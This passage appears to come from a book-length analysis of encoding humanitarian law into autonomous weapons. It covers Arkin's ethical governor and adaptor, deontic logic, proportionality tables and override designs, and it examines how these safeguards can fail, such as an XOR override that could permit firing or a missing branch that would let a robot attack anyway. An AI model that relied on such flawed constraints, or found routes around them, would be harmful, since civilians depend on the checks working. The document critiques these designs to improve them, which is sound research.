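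The three versions give different results for the six men at the clinic. A rule based on proximity protects them whoever they are. Under a rule based on damage, the robot may attack if it has a weapon small enough to leave the clinic intact. The treaty rule doesn't decide the matter, because the clinic is not the target. Whether the robot may attack then depends on whether the men are fighters or guards and on the danger to the patients.

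Designers could add the exception in Article 19 to the formula:

TargetIsHospital AND NOT (HarmfulUse AND WarningGiven AND WarningIgnored)

This is closer to the law, but every added condition is something else the robot can get wrong. It would have to judge whether a person at a window is a sniper or a guard, and whether an hour was enough time to move patients out of intensive care. If it got these wrong, it could attack a working hospital. Leaving the exception out also has a risk, since fighters who know that the robot never attacks hospitals can shoot from one. For now it seems better to leave it out and have a human commander decide such cases. Arkin's definition allows this because holding fire is always permissible, though soldiers pinned down by fire from a hospital would have to get help from elsewhere.

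### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Logicians have a formal language for rules of this kind. *Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and its modern form goes back to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. If a is an action, Ob(a) means that a is obligatory, Fo(a) that it is forbidden and Pe(a) that it is permitted. One of these notions is enough to define the others:

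- Fo(a) = Ob(not a). To forbid an action is to require that nobody do it.
- Pe(a) = not Fo(a). An action is permitted if it is not forbidden.

In the standard version, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so Pe(a) follows from Ob(a). The reverse does not hold.

The prototype uses very little of this. Its logical forms use propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words such as AND and NOT, and the type field supplies the rest. Arkin told Weng that most of his group's work rests on first-order predicate logic, which can also refer to objects and their relations ("every hospital within range of this weapon"). He thinks the logic doesn't have to be deep because so much is explicit. This is right for a mission boundary but less convincing for cultural property, where the treaty and the formula are both explicit but don't match.

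Deontic logic is most useful for spotting conflicts. Suppose the mission orders oblige the robot to bomb a convoy, but a prohibition applies because every available bomb would damage the hospital. Bombing the convoy is then both obligatory, Ob(a), and forbidden, Fo(a), which standard deontic logic treats as a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned from both constraints could derive a permission to bomb the hospital itself. The prototype avoids this by giving prohibitions absolute priority over obligations, so the robot holds fire.

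Obligations can also compete with each other. If the orders require the robot to engage two convoys and it has only one missile left, either launch satisfies an obligation, and the constraints don't determine which convoy to engage. Prohibitions on lethal force can never conflict with each other, because doing nothing satisfies all of them. Conflicts would become possible if C also contained duties to act. For example, a duty to warn civilians by radio can conflict with an order to keep radio silence. The treaty settles this conflict by requiring a warning unless circumstances do not permit one, and the designers would then have to define those circumstances.

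The permissions in rules of engagement fit the format badly because the prototype has no type for them. A typical rule allows troops to fire on people who show hostile intent. The officer who writes it seldom requires them to fire, because he cannot know what they will find. They might be able to capture the person or follow him to his commander, or they might need their last missile for a more serious threat. Self-defence is a partial exception, since the American standing rules have long described defending one's unit as a commander's obligation as well as a right.

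An engineer who rewrites every "may" as "must" adds an instruction that nobody gave. The robot would attack every enemy it lawfully could, including a courier whom human soldiers would have let pass to see where he went. It would be safer to leave the permissions as an outer limit and have an officer select, for each mission, the targets the robot must engage. This takes more of the officer's time, but a person then decides which of the permitted targets to attack.

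### Requiring a proof

Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello give deontic logic a much larger role in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), which Arkin's group cites as a model for the logical form. In their method, human overseers choose an ethical code and engineers write it in deontic logic. The robot may act only if it can prove that the action is permissible under the code. Their example is robots that care for hospital patients. Overseers should be able to read the reasons for a robot's behaviour beforehand, in ordinary language. A machine-checked proof makes this possible.

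In the prototype, a prohibition blocks a launch only if its formula comes out true, so it doesn't block a launch when the sensors miss a hospital. A robot that had to prove there was no hospital in the blast area would instead hold fire until it had evidence of that. It would also hold fire if it ran out of time before finding a proof. Doing nothing is the right way for a weapon to fail, though it would be wrong for a life-support machine.

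But a proof's conclusion is only as reliable as its premises. If the robot's map wrongly shows an empty warehouse where the hospital is, the robot can prove, without any logical error, that bombing the building is permissible. A badly translated rule causes the same problem. Proving that the robot followed the cultural-property formula would not correct the mismatch between the formula and the treaty.

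### Tests taken from the targeting process

A constraint of Arkin's kind can forbid a launch, but some legal duties require comparing targets. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) of the first Additional Protocol obliges the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. A formula about a single target cannot express this duty, because whether an attack is lawful depends on which other targets are available.

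In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers therefore start from the way commanders plan attacks. In NATO's six-step procedure, commanders analyse their goals, the possible targets and the available weapons, then assign weapons to targets, carry out the attack and assess the results. They apply distinction and Article 57(3) when analysing targets, and proportionality, the duty to minimise civilian harm and the bans on particular weapons when analysing weapons. They repeat these tests up to the moment of attack in case something has changed.

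In this framework, a "decision" is a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. Each decision has two scores, the expected military advantage (MA) and the expected incidental harm to civilians (IH). Three of the legal tests then become short formulas.

| Legal rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Prefer the less harmful of two similar targets | If MAₓ ≈ MAᵧ and IHₓ < IHᵧ, select x |
| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | A decision is legal only if IH / MA ≤ p, where p is a fixed limit |
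| Minimise civilian harm | Select the decision with the lowest IH / MA |

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) develops this into a system of 13 modules. Some modules prepare information, for instance by listing the available decisions and predicting their results, and may use machine learning. The modules that apply the legal tests use explicit rules, so that people can later check why the system chose an attack. A decision must pass the three tests in the table, meet the commander's goals and respect the weapons treaties. The system ranks the remaining decisions by military advantage. Commanders need not delegate everything and could, for example, use only the module for minimising harm. Arkin's prototype has no way to choose between targets, though it does compare weapons and release positions for the same target.

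A legal rule is also easy to misstate as a formula. The 2023 formulas make the test for similar targets too narrow by replacing "≈" with "=". Two attacks with advantage scores of 10.0 and 10.1 therefore no longer count as similar, and the system may choose the one that endangers more civilians.

The proportionality formula has a worse problem, because the 2023 version, as printed, can reject an attack for bringing too much advantage. It replaces IH with a score for civilian welfare, Civ, which rises as harm falls, and an attack passes if MA ≤ p × Civ. With p = 1 and Civ = 5 (both invented), an attack with an advantage of 4 passes, but one that does the same harm to civilians and has an advantage of 6 fails. In law, a greater advantage can only make a given amount of harm easier to justify.

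Tests that are each correct can also give a wrong result when combined. Suppose attack A has an advantage of 2 and a harm of 0.1, and attack B has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 1. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, so only A passes the minimisation test. If the commander needs an advantage of at least 5, A is ruled out too. No attack remains, so the system errs on the side of holding fire. B might be lawful, because the law requires only *feasible* precautions and A would not achieve what the commander needs.

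All these errors can be fixed, and Zurek and colleagues describe their translation of the rules as semi-formal. Still, a team that included people from both law and computer science made these errors in only a few lines. A full set of constraints for a real weapon would be far longer.

Even with perfect formulas, engineers would still need a way to score outcomes. Zurek and colleagues note that any commander would prefer 5 civilian deaths to 10, but commanders may disagree about whether killing a health worker is worse than killing a farmer, or whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. Engineers could write a scoring formula themselves or train a model on scores people have given to example outcomes. Zurek and colleagues identify this scoring, rather than the legal reasoning, as the main technical and moral difficulty. They also make the large assumption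 that a function exists to remove unlawful targets from the list.

A six-page conference paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), reports an experimental verification of such a system. Zurek and colleagues say the experiment covers some of the legal tests, and they leave experiments on scoring to future work. The experiment is therefore evidence for something few critics doubted, that a computer can apply such formulas once it has the numbers.

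*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) turns legal rules on targeting into metrics for grading the military decisions of large language models, rather than into constraints on a weapon. It takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from the "non-combatant casualty value", a concept in US military doctrine. Errors in a metric are less dangerous than errors in a constraint, because they affect a model's test results rather than whether a weapon kills someone.

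It also matters who writes the constraints, because the programmer who decides what "proximity" means may never have read the treaty. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* describes private software suppliers as active participants in making American combat systems comply with the law, because their software largely determines whether anyone can show that a weapon behaves predictably. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, presented at a conference in Brussels in June, Kwik (2026) lists translating the law into concrete specifications among the problems developers face, and adds that many developers lack legal expertise.

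### Whether the law can be codified at all

Careful drafting cannot remove every doubt about what a rule covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general rules have an "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's toy car. Such doubts remain because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they would want in the cases they failed to foresee. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation* finds that many provisions of targeting law are also open-textured and depend heavily on context.

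Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a more ambitious objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement, which also requires an ability such as moral imagination or perceiving certain facts as morally important. They think robots cannot have these abilities even in principle, and so cannot replicate moral judgement. If they are right, the objection applies wherever the law itself calls for moral judgement, such as when a commander must decide whether civilian deaths would be excessive.

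In *LAWS and the Law*, Kevin Schieman (2024) of the US Military Academy names three difficulties for machines that must follow abstract rules such as the laws of war. The rules are of different kinds, the meaning of their terms varies, and applying them can require "global reasoning", in which almost anything the machine knows might matter. A ban on blinding lasers and a duty to take feasible precautions, for instance, are very different instructions. In global reasoning, the date of a festival or a rumour of a ceasefire could change how a robot should interpret a crowd of armed men, and no designer would think to list every such fact in a formula.

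Arkin can accept much of this, since he aims only for bounded morality on a narrow mission. Let K be the set of launches the constraints allow and L, as before, the set the law allows. The constraints prevent unlawful attacks as long as K lies inside L, even if the two sets don't match exactly. The designers can therefore leave out every doubtful case, much as a park keeper could admit only people on foot and never have to decide about roller skates. An attack on a warship far from any civilians raises no question of excessive civilian harm, and Kwik and colleagues note that the tests for proportionality and minimisation can be skipped when a weapon will operate only among military targets.

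This is the best reply to the objection, and it makes an exact translation of the law unnecessary. It still assumes that designers can recognise the clear cases. Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, imagined veterans who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the ban should apply to it, so even an apparently clear case can depend on the purpose of the rule. Similarly, a soldier in enemy uniform who walks towards a checkpoint with a rifle looks like a clearly lawful target, but he may be coming to hand the rifle over. Designers can add a constraint about surrender, but they have to think of this case first, and they have to do the same for other such cases.

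Machine learning is an alternative to writing a list of rules. A model could learn from thousands of examples which attacks experienced officers consider lawful, and might pick up distinctions that none of them could put into words. Purves and colleagues would deny that this amounts to moral judgement, but a model could match the officers' verdicts without it. Arkin's definition faces a greater difficulty, because a learned verdict has no origin field. Nobody could trace it to an article of a treaty, as "derived from" the Laws of War requires. The framework of Zurek and colleagues compromises by combining explicit legal formulas with scores that may be learned, and leaves the judgement that resists codification to the scores. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, similarly warns that officers who rely on decision-support software may make decisions that are "algorithmically justified"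 and still break the law.

Human soldiers don't apply the full law in the field. Many carry a card with a few rules, which works tolerably well because they fill the gaps with common sense and can ask a superior. A robot given the same card would lack that common sense, so it can use simple rules safely only if they err on the side of holding fire. The army then has to accept that the robot will refuse many attacks a lawyer would have approved.

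## Checking a proposed response

A robot needs a component that checks each proposal to fire against the constraints before the weapon is launched. Arkin's group built one in 2009 and named it the *ethical governor*, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and every lethal response has to pass through it. It works even on a robot whose control is purely reactive.

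One part of the governor converts the proposed response, the sensor data, the mission boundaries and any outside intelligence into short statements such as "the target is in the kill zone" (an area in which the orders allow attacks). Another part fetches the active constraints and uses these statements to work out which of the logical forms are true. The governor repeats this process in every control cycle that brings it a proposal, so earlier permission doesn't carry over. It makes its last check before release and cannot call back a bomb that is already falling.

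### What has to be in place first

The governor's algorithm is a loop that runs only while someone has authorised the robot to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. The instruction to engage a target is inside the loop, so the robot can't fire if any of these conditions lapses.

"Military necessity" has a narrower meaning in the prototype than in the law. It is a number from 1 (low) to 5 (high) that reflects how much the mission needs a particular target destroyed. Even a level 1 target has some necessity, and the robot may attack it if nobody else would be harmed. This condition rules out very little by itself, and the number matters mainly later, when the software weighs civilian harm.

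Arkin and colleagues designed the responsibility advisor as a program that an operator must work through before a mission. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the last training course, and the program checks them. The operator then picks a mission that a commander has approved. The program presents each obligation to use force in turn, with news reports of similar cases, and then any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types his or her name to accept responsibility.

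The group tested this by having an experimenter play a new user and prepare two missions. One was based on a group of Taliban fighters in a cemetery. The other came from a video in which a helicopter crew fires on three men planting a bomb, and the pilot is then told to kill the one who is only wounded. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. This is evidence that the warnings appear on the screen, but not that operators take them in, since people often agree to text they haven't read. The group was also running experiments on whether users who get the advice follow the law more closely than users who don't.

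### The four checks

Once the loop is running, a proposed attack has to pass four checks.

| Check | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The robot has identified the target with enough certainty (λ has reached the threshold τ, which people set before the mission) | The robot reports its status and the loop starts again |
| Every active prohibition is false | If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies him as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take him prisoner. Otherwise it holds fire, reports, replans and continues the mission |
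| At least one active obligation is true | The robot holds fire and continues the mission |
| Some combination of weapon and release position keeps the expected harm proportionate | The robot holds fire and continues the mission |

The robot fires only if all four checks succeed, so their order doesn't affect whether it fires, but it does affect what happens afterwards. Suppose the six men are too close to the clinic and there is also no order to attack them. Because the prohibitions come before the obligations, the robot reports that the clinic rule stopped it, and its planner can look for another approach. If the obligations came first, the robot would fly on, and nobody would learn that it had proposed a strike beside a clinic.

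The last check, unlike the others, can change the response that the robot proposed. The software searches the available weapons and release positions, as it does for the convoy near the hospital. It tests each candidate against the prohibitions again, because a new release position may bring a different building into the blast.

The group's 2009 listing of the algorithm, about twenty lines long, has a gap at this point. The robot optimises proportionality and then, on the next line, engages the target, with no branch for a search that finds no acceptable option. An engineer who copied the listing literally would have built a robot that attacks even when it fails to find a proportionate way to do so. The accompanying description makes clear that the prototype holds fire in that case, and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, includes a later version of the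 listing with the missing branch.

The branch for surrender also gives less protection than it seems to, because the robot reaches it only when some prohibition is true. If one of the six men drops his rifle and raises his hands, his surrender rules out an attack only if the designers wrote a prohibition on attacking people who surrender and the robot detects that he is doing so. The branch determines only what the robot does after that. The dropped rifle might instead lower the robot's confidence that he is a combatant. He would then fail the identification check, so the robot would not attack him, but it would not ask anyone to take him prisoner either.

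### The cemetery

The group tested the governor on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that flies a set route and searches for targets. It has orders to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. There are no known high-priority targets in the area, so the military necessity is 2. The group gave the aircraft a crude controller that tries to attack every enemy it has identified, so that any restraint had to come from the governor.

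In the first kill zone, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The scenario loosely follows a real case from 2006, when the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The controller proposes an attack, and the governor generates evidence that includes these four statements:

- The target is within the kill zone.
- The robot has identified the target.
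- The target is near a cultural landmark.
- The target is a gathering of soldiers.

The governor then evaluates the prohibitions. The one on leaving the mission area is false because the soldiers are in a kill zone, but the second and third statements make both halves of the cultural-property rule true. One true prohibition is enough to rule out lethal force, so the governor sends a suppression message to its final gate, the "lethality permitter", which removes the lethal part of the response, and the aircraft resumes its mission. The governor also reports the cultural-property rule as the reason. It doesn't evaluate the obligation to attack enemy gatherings, because a violated prohibition ends the check.

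This shows that the parts work together. The software can turn a scene into statements, match them to a stored rule, overrule a controller that always tries to fire, and give the reason. That was worth establishing in 2009 because Arkin had previously described the design only on paper. But the test was very easy, since the simulation supplied facts that a real aircraft would have to work out for itself (accurate perception is an assumption of the whole project), and the designers knew the right answer when they wrote the scenario. Arkin and colleagues describe their constraints as a proof of concept, not as a full account of what a battlefield requires. A few such scenarios also can't show how often the software makes mistakes.

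The robot also reaches the right answer for a reason that has little to do with the people present. A funeral may well include the dead men's parents and children, but the rule that stops the attack concerns the location. If the soldiers held the same funeral in an open field, the cultural-property rule would no longer apply, but the order to attack gatherings would. The outcome would depend on whether the software had detected the mourners and how it weighed their deaths. The group would have learned more about how well the governor protects civilians from a scenario set in an open field.

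### Inside the behaviours

An engineer can also apply the constraints outside the governor. In his final report to the Army, Arkin recommends suppressing unethical behaviour after the robot proposes it, building the constraints into the behaviours from the start, and adapting the robot after something has gone wrong. He means these methods to work together.

He calls building the constraints into the behaviours themselves *ethical behavioural control*. An attack behaviour with built-in constraints might follow the six men at a distance while they are near the clinic and propose a launch only once they have left. A robot with only a governor could repeat the same forbidden proposal every cycle, because its attack behaviour has no information about the clinic. But engineers would have to write each constraint into every behaviour that can use force, and rewrite them all whenever a commander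 changed the orders. The governor needs only one copy of the constraints, which it applies to the merged response.

The governor and the behaviours use the same sensors, map and constraints, so they can make the same mistakes. Suppose the behaviours let through one unlawful launch in 100 and the governor misses one in 100 (both figures are invented). If their mistakes were unrelated, only one unlawful launch in 10,000 would get past both. With shared mistakes, the combined figure could be close to one in 100. For example, if the clinic isn't on the map, neither will protect it. The governor mainly helps against programming errors in the behaviours. To catch mistakes about the world, it would need a separate source of information, such as a different sensor or a person who knows the district.

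### After the harm

Arkin's third place is the *ethical adaptor*, which acts only after the robot has used force. After each strike, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If this estimate exceeds the damage it predicted before firing by more than a set margin, the robot increases a running total called guilt. The name comes from a psychological model that Arkin and colleagues adapted, and they stress that the robot doesn't feel anything.

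The amount added is a × (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + w₄n₄). The n's measure four kinds of harm and the w's are their weights. The scaling factor a is 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The full formula also has terms for criticism from operators and for the robot's own guilt threshold, but the group's worked example leaves out both.

| Harm | Weight | Amount in the example |
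|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 | 1 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 | 1 |

In the example, a robot helicopter on a mission of medium necessity drops a guided bomb and predicts no harm to civilians. Ground troops find two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The increase in guilt is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. The friendly casualties contribute 0 × ∞, which is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, so a program would need a special rule to treat it as zero. Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, lowest for the most destructive weapons, and 57.75 is above the limit for the bombs, so the helicopter has to use Hellfire missiles against its next target. When these also kill more civilians than predicted,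 guilt reaches its maximum of 100 and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still carry out reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed the mission.

The group calls these numbers arbitrary placeholders, so it would be unfair to object that one friendly casualty outweighs any number of civilians, but the structure deserves more attention. The two deaths add only 1.5 to the total, while exceeding the allowance adds 37.5. If a strike kills exactly as many civilians as the software predicted, the comparison adds nothing. "Guilt" is therefore closer to a measure of how badly the robot's predictions have failed. This is worth measuring, because the proportionality check relies on those predictions, and a robot whose predictions keep failing shouldn't carry out strikes.

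Reducing the number for important missions is odder. The same mistake would add 77 on a low-necessity mission and 38.5 on a high-necessity one, so the robot keeps its bombs for longer when the target matters more. The proportionality check already allows for more civilian harm when a target is important, and a mission's importance doesn't make a faulty estimate more reliable.

The adaptor also depends on someone discovering the harm. If no troops had been nearby to find the bodies, only the damaged building would have counted, and the increase would have been 0.75 × 25 = 18.75. In either case, the adaptor responds only after the civilians are dead. It is useful for limiting a run of bad strikes, but only the governor and the behaviours can prevent the first one.

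### Overrides

The governor sets a variable called permission to fire, which a human operator can override in either direction. Arkin and colleagues combine this variable and the operator's override with an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true.

| Governor permits firing | Operator overrides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The robot can't fire |
| No | Yes | The robot can fire despite the governor |
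| Yes | No | The robot can fire |
| Yes | Yes | The robot can't fire |

A single operator can override the system to stop an attack at once, without giving a reason. To permit a forbidden attack, the operator must read an explanation of each constraint the attack would violate and tick off the constraints one by one. Two authorised people must approve the override, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The system then logs the override and notifies lawyers in the US military as well as international authorities.

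The exclusive OR is a poor choice for the override. Suppose an operator overrides the governor to stop a launch, and a moment later an ambulance arrives and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still in force, the table now gives "the robot can fire", so the operator's attempt to stop the attack permits it. The rule that two people must approve would prevent this, provided that the software required the second approval whenever the governor's verdict changed. It would be simpler to use separate signals for authorising and stopping an attack. If G is the governor's permission, A an authorisation by two people and S the stop signal, the robot may fire only when (G OR A) AND NOT S is true, so S always prevents it from firing.

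People who override a robot's refusal take responsibility for everything that follows. In Arkin's terms, the machine stops being an autonomous robot and becomes an extension of the soldier, like a rifle. The idea comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a leader facing imminent catastrophe may have to override the rights that the laws of war protect. The rights still stand, and the leader must bear the guilt of violating them. Arkin's group wants the robot to follow the law whatever the consequences, and would leave any such exception to humans.

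Two officers can override the definition, but they can't change its verdict. The launch still violates C and still belongs to P_l-unethical, and there is now a record of who ordered it and what they had read beforehand. The definition keeps its meaning, just as a law against murder does even though people are able to commit murder. But the override breaks the requirement that only permissible responses may reach the weapons. The army can no longer promise that the robot never makes an attack that its own constraints forbid. It can promise only that two people have to approve such an attack first, and the operator's immediate superior may be the person who wanted it.

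The override is also hard to reconcile with another of the group's claims, that a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. In Arkin's survey, 59% of respondents agreed that it should have that right. If two officers can cancel the robot's refusal, it is only a warning that takes a formal procedure to dismiss. When a human pilot refuses to bomb the clinic, the officers have to find another pilot, who may also refuse.

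The best practical argument for an override is that the robot may be wrong about the facts. For example, an operator may know that the hospital on the robot's map moved out last year. But the operator could instead correct the map and have the governor run its checks again, which would keep all the other constraints in force. An override might also be reasonable when the constraint comes from the mission orders, since the commander who wrote an order can usually change it lawfully. The software could use each constraint's origin field to treat such orders differently from the Laws of War, but only if the field is accurate, which it probably isn't in the cemetery scenario.

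Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overriding a prohibition and say that it may be wise to leave the option out of the design, so that the system can err only by not firing. In the later paper, they let operators override the ethical adaptor and restore the weapons it has disabled, if the operators explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review. This is less serious than overriding the law, because the adaptor's limit is an extra precaution and the governor can still check each attack. But operators would be restoring the weapons just after the robot's predictions had failed badly enough for the adaptor to disable them.

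It seems better to keep the stop and leave out the override for prohibitions. The drawback is that no one could override a prohibition in the kind of catastrophe Walzer describes, even if the robot were the only weapon within reach. That combination must be very rare, while officers impatient with a cautious machine would be present on every mission.

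## Deciding whether expected civilian harm is excessive

The governor's fourth check compares the civilian harm that an attack would probably do with the value of the target. It is the hardest constraint to write. Whether the six men are inside the mission area is a question of fact, even if the robot gets it wrong, but officers who agree on everything the missile would do may still disagree about whether the patients' deaths would be excessive. Arkin's definition allows only two verdicts, so somebody has to turn the comparison into a yes or a no.

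### The treaty test and the reasonable commander

The first Additional Protocol bans attacks that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who studied customary law for the Red Cross, conclude that state practice has made this rule binding custom in every kind of armed conflict. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that each attack has to pass the test separately, so a commander can't excuse one disproportionate strike by citing a month of careful ones.

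A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign described the comparison as one "between unlike quantities and values". *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of experts in Quebec, quotes this remark alongside an Israeli military manual's statement that there is "no set formula" for the weighing. The committee suggested relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". A court would consider what a competent and conscientious officer could have decided with the information reasonably available at the time. The actual commander's sincere belief doesn't settle the question, nor does a judge's later view that he would have chosen differently.

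This standard allows more than one lawful answer, and the committee accepted that experienced commanders would not always agree in close cases. Lawyers also disagree about what "excessive" means. When an American army lawyer asked a panel of specialists in 2007, their answers ranged from damage that would shock the conscience to damage that was merely unreasonable. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar, making an attack a war crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be "clearly excessive". That wording is too permissive for a design constraint, because an attack can be unlawful without being a crime.

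Gisel also cites the 1987 Red Cross commentary, which says that some cases are clear and that the interests of civilians should prevail in those that give reason to hesitate. A designer can apply this by having the robot classify expected civilian harm as "acceptable", "doubtful" or "excessive" and not attack in either of the last two cases, though someone still has to decide where doubt begins.

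### Double effect and double intention

Arkin's group based the check on the doctrine of *double effect*, an idea from moral philosophy usually traced to Thomas Aquinas. It permits an act with a foreseen bad effect as well as a good one if the act is not wrong in itself, the person aims only at the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to outweigh the bad. A pilot who bombs fighters while knowing that some patients will die might meet these conditions, but a pilot who bombs the patients to make the fighters surrender does not, even if the same number of people die.

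The last condition is the proportionality comparison again, so the doctrine gives an engineer no method for making it. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer raises a different objection, that an attacker can easily leave civilian deaths out of his aims. He could flatten a district while truthfully saying that he wanted only to hit the barracks. Walzer therefore requires a *double intention*. The attacker must aim at the military target and also try to reduce the harm he foresees, accepting some risk to himself. One of Walzer's examples is the Free French pilots who bombed targets in occupied France from a low altitude, which made their bombing more precise but put them in more danger.

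A robot has no intentions, so the prototype replaces Walzer's second intention with a search for a weapon and release position to reduce civilian harm. Walzer's duty suits a machine better than a pilot in one respect, because an army can fly a robot low and risk only equipment. But the prototype's search is weaker than that duty. It starts with the most effective weapon and finds the release position with the least expected harm. If that harm is acceptable, the search stops, even if a smaller weapon would have harmed nobody. The prototype also has no option to wait for bystanders to leave.

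### The necessity table

Even the least harmful way to attack may do terrible harm. To decide whether to accept that harm, the prototype looks up the combination of the target's military necessity, on the scale from 1 to 5, and one of four levels of collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
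| 1 (low) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 (high) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Arkin's group calls these values purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to treat them as a proposal for a real weapon, but they show what such a table would need. Levels 3 and 4 are identical, so an officer who raises a target from 3 to 4 doesn't change what the robot may do. At level 5 the robot may cause high collateral damage, and the table sets no upper limit on "high". The robot would therefore never hold fire on grounds of proportionality against those targets, whether it expected 20 civilian deaths or 2,000. The law exempts no target from the proportionality test. A fifth column for extreme harm, forbidden at every level, would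 set that limit.

The rows rate the target, while the treaty concerns the advantage expected from a particular attack. A strike with a one-in-ten chance of hitting an enemy headquarters offers much less advantage than one that is almost certain to hit, but the headquarters has the same rating in both cases. Destroying a convoy may also bring less advantage after the air force has destroyed nine others.

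The columns have a similar problem, because the software that estimates the damage counts enemy and friendly casualties and damage to buildings as well as civilian casualties. Under the treaty, only harm to civilians and civilian objects belongs on that side of the comparison. If enemy deaths raised the total, an attack on a larger enemy force would be harder to justify just because the force was larger. The group doesn't say how these counts combine or how many deaths make the damage "medium".

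### The convoy

The group tested the table on the same simulated aircraft that held its fire at the cemetery. In its second kill zone, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy. A hospital is close by to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north and a stationary taxi is to the south. The aircraft has identified the vehicles, no rule prohibits attacking the vehicles themselves, and its orders require it to engage convoys. The first three checks therefore succeed, and whether the aircraft may fire depends on proportionality.

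The software searches through the release positions. It rejects any from which the blast would damage the hospital, because damaging hospitals is prohibited however important the target is. It also rejects those from which the blast would damage the apartment building, because targets in this area have a necessity of 2, which allows only low collateral damage. Eventually it finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. No position would remove all risk to civilians. The governor classes the remaining harm as low and permits the attack.

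At level 1 the same attack would have been forbidden, and the people in the taxi would have been safe. At level 5 the apartment building would have lost its protection if every available position endangered it. The aircraft could then have killed everyone inside, though it still could not have damaged the hospital next door. Hospitals have special protection in law, but the apartment residents are civilians too, and an open-ended table entry shouldn't decide whether they can be killed.

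The verdict is also less certain than it appears in the simulation. The group sets the necessity at 2 but describes it as "moderate" in its account of this scenario. If moderate meant 3, medium damage would be allowed, and the apartment building would be protected only if hitting it counted as high damage.

A human pilot might have circled for a few minutes to see if the taxi would leave. Waiting can make things worse, since the convoy may escape or drive into a busier street. But the treaty requires feasible precautions, and Walzer's second intention also supports taking them, so the robot should at least compare attacking now with attacking later.

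### One more casualty

The table needs boundaries between its columns. Suppose "low" means 1 to 3 expected civilian deaths, "medium" means 4 to 10, and "high" means 11 or more. These figures are invented.

| Expected civilian deaths | Category | Necessity 2 | Necessity 3 or 4 | Necessity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Low | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 4 | Medium | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
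| 10 | Medium | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| 11 | High | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

If the aircraft counts three people in the taxi, it may attack the convoy. If it then notices a child asleep on the back seat, the expected deaths rise to four and the same attack becomes unethical. For a target at level 3, the ethical status of the attack would not change between three and ten expected deaths.

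Any rule with a cut-off treats neighbouring cases differently, but few people think this makes speed limits useless. The robot's inability to estimate deaths to the nearest person is more worrying. If it estimates three deaths but the true figure could be anything from one to five, the verdict depends largely on luck. The designers could have the robot use the top of the range instead, so that it would treat this attack as one with five expected deaths and hold fire.

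Designers also have to decide what "expected" means. A strike with a 10% chance of killing 30 people causes three deaths on average, the same as a strike that is certain to kill three, but a reasonable commander might well refuse the first and accept the second. In the treaty, the word refers to what the attacker can foresee, which need not be a statistical average, so a designer who uses the average is making a choice that the treaty doesn't require.

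### Whether a scale exists

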